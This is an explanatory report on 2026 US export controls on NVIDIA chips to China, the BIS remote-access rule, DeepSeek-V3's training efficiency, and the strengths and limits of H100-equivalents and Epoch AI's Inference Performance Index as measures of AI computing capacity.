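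NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of its reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter. At $30,000 a chip, roughly the price of an H100 in 2023, those sales would amount to 80,000 chips.

A much larger number of H200s, about 600,000, were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, according to people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At the same assumed price they would be worth $18 billion, so NVIDIA can't have counted most of them as sales that quarter. Beijing did not want Chinese companies to become more reliant on US technology. Officials had reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training, and wanted companies to run their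 finished models on Chinese processors.

On 17 November NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She had replaced Jensen Huang, who resigned the week before. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. NVIDIA also announced a board committee on national security and trade that day, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, speaking of national security "making major changes in our marketplace". The change of leadership may have contributed, but Beijing's import limits would have been reason enough to stop shipping chips that were going into a warehouse.

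### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use Hopper chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in other countries. Since October 2023, BIS had required licences for controlled chips bought by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but it did not control rentals. In 2009 it had taken the view that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). CSET pointed out this gap soon after the 2023 rule came out.

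The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close the remote-access gap in November 2026. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. BIS filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on publication three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that were already serving such customers on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

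The rule requires anyone who exports or transfers the chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is the capacity of about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing a single job among connected sites. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts using them this way.

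BIS also added licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that chips would be diverted from those countries. There was an exception for US-based companies. BIS formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had never enforced.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

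DeepSeek-V3, which the company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the best-documented example of what a Chinese developer could do with restricted chips. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. The main training run took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million.

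The H800's weak point was communication. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the model sends every token to 8 of 256 "experts" (separate blocks of weights), which DeepSeek had spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Without further measures, the GPUs would have spent about as long exchanging data as computing. DeepSeek's engineers reduced or hid most of that time:

- They allowed each token to visit experts in at most four servers. A token crossed the slower network once per server and then travelled over NVLink to the right GPU.
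- They reserved 20 of each chip's 132 multiprocessors for moving data.
- They wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that processes two streams of data in opposite directions through the model, so that one can compute while the other communicates.
- They saved enough memory to avoid splitting individual matrices among the GPUs of a server. Meta did this for Llama 3, and it relies heavily on fast NVLink.

The export rules had not reduced the H800's FP8 speed, and DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the matrix multiplications in training. It scaled weights in blocks of 128 × 128 and activations in groups of 128. It found that Hopper's Tensor Cores kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up FP8 products, so its software moved the running totals into 32-bit arithmetic at regular intervals. In trials on smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in a 16-bit run.

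The usual estimate of six operations per weight per token gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3's main training run, or about 343 teraFLOP/s per GPU. Meta got 380 to 430 from its H100s. The comparison is rough because Meta used 16-bit arithmetic and eight times as many chips, but the H800's slower links clearly did not severely limit its performance. DeepSeek's much lower training cost came more from the model's design, which uses 37 billion weights per token, compared with 405 billion for Llama 3. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

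DeepSeek priced the GPU-hours at $2 each, which gives the widely quoted cost of $5.6 million. DeepSeek says in its report that this excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries, and it reflects an assumed rental price rather than what the company paid for hardware. At the 2023 server price of $46,250 per GPU, 2,048 chips would cost $95 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips altogether.

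V3 is good evidence against the 2022 rule, which let Chinese companies buy chips with all of the H100's arithmetic speed. Many people took it as proof that export controls had failed, but it is much weaker evidence against the 2023 limits. On 2,048 H20s, the same run would have taken about a year at the share of peak speed that DeepSeek got from its H800s, and at least nine weeks even at the H20's full 8-bit speed, which no real job reaches. The remote-access rule would not necessarily have stopped the run either, because a cluster of 760 H100s, which is around the new threshold, could repeat all of V3's training in about five months.

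### Did the controls work?

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power determines how many large models a country can train and how many people can use them. If Chinese factories can't make enough good chips, withholding NVIDIA's slows China down even if its engineers are excellent. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave this argument some support in 2024 when he said his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could make the same efficiency gains on far more chips.

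Prices in China suggest a severe shortage as well. According to AsiaOne, an eight-GPU H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) at the end of October 2026, three times as much as a year earlier, and Chinese chips had yet to match the H200. But the US government wasn't solely responsible. Hopper chips became scarcer everywhere in 2026, and the price in China rose while Washington was approving H200 sales and Beijing was blocking them.

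A bigger weakness in the case for the controls is that the US never kept them tight for long. Chinese companies could buy H800s for much of 2023 and H20s for more than a year after that. They could rent better chips abroad until November 2026, and some bought them through smugglers. The controls made computing power more expensive and less convenient for Chinese developers, but the record can't show what a strict ban would have done. The public evidence is also nearly all about commercial companies, so it reveals little about the policy's military aims.

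NVIDIA argues that selling to China serves US interests because Chinese developers who write software for its chips will keep wanting more of them, while a ban gives Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei a protected market in which to improve. In April 2026, Huang called conceding the market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. NVIDIA gains from this argument, but there is good evidence that Chinese companies still prefer its products when they can get them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards by October 2026, according to AsiaOne. These are weaker cards that comply with the export rules. The orders were worth over $35 billion at list prices, nearly 15 times NVIDIA's licensed Hopper sales that quarter.

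But dependence requires Beijing's consent. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 as soon as Washington allowed sales again, and then did the same with the H200. NVIDIA could plausibly reply that the controls caused this, because the sudden H20 ban showed Beijing how easily the US could cut off supplies. However, China had been funding its own chip industry since well before 2022. More H200 sales also seem unlikely to restore the old dependence, because Beijing reportedly planned to import a limited number for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and to reserve the growing business of running models for Chinese manufacturers.

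## What does an H100-equivalent measure, and how far can it be trusted?

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing capacity of one H100. Analysts use the unit to add up chips of different makes and generations, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI, defines it by peak arithmetic speed. Its *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip has no 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed.

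*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, instead uses total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules. The two definitions agree on most chips, because halving the number of bits in each number usually doubles the speed. The table applies both definitions to four other chips. The GB300 is a Blackwell GPU that NVIDIA sells mainly in racks of 72, called NVL72.

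| | Peak 8-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | H100e, Epoch AI's definition | H100e, Dean's definition | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 | not counted | 1.2 |
| GB300 | about 5,000 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

Dean counts only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000 and a performance density of at least 4, which excludes the H20. The GB300 scores higher under Dean's definition because TPP uses whichever number format gives the highest result, and the GB300 does 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit.

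### Counting the chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell. For NVIDIA, Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes an estimate that starts from revenue:

1. Take NVIDIA's quarterly revenue from data-centre computing, leaving out networking. In the year to January 2025 it was $102.3 billion.
2. Divide it among chip models, mostly on the basis of what NVIDIA told investors. The H100 and H200 brought in about 80% in 2023 and 2024.
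3. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated price. For the H100 and H200 in 2024, Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000, with a central value of $28,200.
4. Convert the number of chips into H100e.

These rounded inputs imply that NVIDIA sold about 2.9 million H100s and H200s that year. Varying only the price within its range gives estimates from 2.6 to 3.3 million.

Epoch AI could check its totals against a late 2025 statement by Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs through October, excluding China, for $100 billion. Epoch AI's model gives a close figure, 4.3 million, but the check isn't fully independent because Epoch AI had raised its price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly to fit Huang's number. The model's Blackwell figure was further off, at 2.54 million GPUs against the 3 million Huang disclosed.

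Huang's total also leaves out the Hopper chips made for China. Analysts estimate that NVIDIA shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024. It sold another $4.6 billion worth in early 2025, which would be 400,000 more chips at Epoch AI's average price. NVIDIA had therefore shipped at least 5.4 million Hopper GPUs by October 2025, not counting H800s. The H20s add only about 200,000 H100e.

Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so an estimate of 1 million chips typically has a range of about 670,000 to 1.5 million. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for NVIDIA and least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. It tries to count chips once they are delivered, even if nobody has installed them yet, and doesn't subtract retired ones. Ignoring retirements makes little difference while sales are growing so fast that recent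 chips make up most of the total.

### How much computing power there is

In early 2025 Epoch AI put the stock of NVIDIA chips at about 4 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a total of more than 15 million by January 2026 for all the makers it tracks. Part of that increase comes from also counting chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

The 15 million figure may already have been out of date. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs in the last quarter of 2025 and puts them at roughly 40% of world supply. At 2.5 H100e each, that implies a world total of about 21 million H100e.

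Growth estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A summary of the data, *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) covers only the capacity sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The first estimate also includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) notes that the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA had not yet reported any revenue from Rubin, Blackwell's successor, in the quarter that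 ended in July 2026.

The most recent estimate is that 8-bit capacity grew 2.6× in a year (Li, 2026, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). If the stock was 15 to 21 million H100e at the start of 2026 and kept growing at that rate, it would reach roughly 40 to 55 million by the end of the year. In April 2025, Dean forecast 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027.

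Google's chips make up a growing share of new supply. Broadcom, which helps design TPUs and sells them to Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. They amounted to 2 million H100e, double the previous quarter's total. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity the leading American developers were using in December 2025, including what they rented:

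| Developer | Median estimate (million H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, less than a third of the 21 million implied for the whole world. These figures depend on more assumptions than the sales data, since developers seldom disclose which chips they use. For OpenAI, Epoch AI started from the company's own reports of its electricity capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Google DeepMind's interval is much wider because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips among the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

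Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to sites in the United States and about 10% to sites in China. The Chinese share includes chips made in China, but it probably understates what Chinese companies can use, because customs records can't show who rents a machine in Malaysia or Singapore.

### From chips to a training run

A total in H100e converts easily into training time. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 H100s, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, about what Meta achieved with Llama 3:

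- Each GPU does 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.
- Together, 100,000 of them do about 4 × 10¹⁹ per second.
- The run takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

The same run would need about 40,000 GB300s or 670,000 H20s if they reached the same utilisation. The H20s would probably fall short, because a developer would have to split the work among nearly seven times as many chips as with H100s and move more data between them. OpenAI's whole fleet of December 2025 could in theory finish the run in less than two days, though OpenAI was using about half of its capacity to serve customers that year.

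### What peak speed leaves out

The unit works reasonably well for training because large training runs spend much of their time on matrix multiplication. It is much less reliable for inference. Arithmetic speed limits how fast a model processes a prompt, since it handles all the tokens in parallel, but memory bandwidth usually matters more when the model generates its output.

The H200 counts as exactly one H100e, yet NVIDIA measured it running Llama 2 70B 1.9 times as fast as an H100. The unit can be further off for the H20, which counts as 0.15 H100e but reads memory 1.2 times as fast as an H100. When serving a single conversation, the H20 is therefore understated by a factor of eight. For training, or for serving a very large number of people at once, 0.15 is about right.

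Peak speed also doesn't reflect the connections between chips. A GB300 in an NVL72 rack can exchange data quickly with 71 others, while a GPU of the same generation in an ordinary server is linked to only seven. The unit leaves out software too. FlashAttention-3 doubled the speed of attention on the H100 without changing the chip's specifications, and a chip with poor software can fall far short of its H100e rating. An 8-bit measure also doesn't count 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips support but the H100 does not.

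### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI responded to these problems in November 2026 with its Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents the index as a comparison that includes memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how much work a chip can do on a fixed set of agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps and must keep a long history available. Scores are in GB300-equivalents.

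According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 by this measure, but 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. A GB300 in an NVL72 rack also scores about 1.9 times as high as a B300, the version of the chip for eight-GPU servers.

Memory capacity can account for most of the tenfold discrepancy. Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, takes up 500 GB in 4-bit form. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, which leaves 140 GB for users' conversations, or 17.5 GB per GPU. An NVL72 rack has 20,700 GB and also needs only one copy of the model, so it has about 280 GB left per GPU, 16 times as much. By Epoch AI's figures for this model, a conversation of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 GB, so the H100 server could hold about 4 such conversations per GPU and the rack about 62. This calculation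 is simpler than Li's model, but it shows how a chip that is 2.5 times as fast can serve far more than 2.5 times as many users.

NVIDIA's own benchmark also shows a large advantage for the newer chip. It recorded 57.5 simultaneous agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The GB300 leads by a factor of 41, even though the H200 has more memory than the H100 in Li's comparison. NVIDIA has an interest in making its new product look good, but the difference between the two estimates, 25 and 41, still suggests that the result depends heavily on the task.

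A chip's inference throughput also depends on how fast each user expects an answer. Nexithon Technologies cites a November test in which a rack of Rubin chips produced 48,929 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests and 804 for five. Each user got 32 tokens per second in the first case and 161 in the second. Any ranking of chips for inference has to assume a model, a typical conversation length and an acceptable speed, and different choices can change the ranking.

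The choice of measure also affects trends. Li finds that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times. A forecast of how many AI agents the world could run, if based on H100e, would therefore have been too low by almost half after one year.

H100e is still useful because anyone can calculate it from published specifications, and a chip's H100e rating doesn't change when a new model or a better program comes out, so totals from different years remain comparable. It also suits questions about training, which the index was not designed for. The index is the better guide to inference, at least for work that resembles its test tasks.

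### Thresholds in rules and agreements

The flaws in the H100-equivalent as a unit matter more in laws than in statistics, because companies can design chips around a legal definition, as NVIDIA did with the H20.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement in 2025. The agreement would place clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. This threshold makes sense for preventing secret training runs, because 16 H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 16 years to repeat the main training run of DeepSeek-V3.

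It would be a weaker limit on running existing models. An operator could own 106 H20s and stay just below 16 H100e by Epoch AI's definition. Those chips would have about 10,000 GB of memory, enough to hold many copies of a trillion-parameter model, and eight times the memory bandwidth of 16 H100s. If the agreement copied Dean's minimum of 4,000 TPP per chip, the H20s wouldn't count at all. The definition would also affect newer chips, since the limit would allow six GB300s by 8-bit performance but only four by TPP.

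The US rule on remote access has a similar weakness. Its threshold of about 760 H100s is equivalent to only 200 GB300s. By the Inference Performance Index, those 200 GB300s could do as much agentic work as 5,000 H100s, so an operator with new chips could do more than six times as much of this work without a licence as one with H100s. A regulator could fix this by adding a separate limit on total memory or memory bandwidth, much as BIS did for individual chips in its January 2026 rule.
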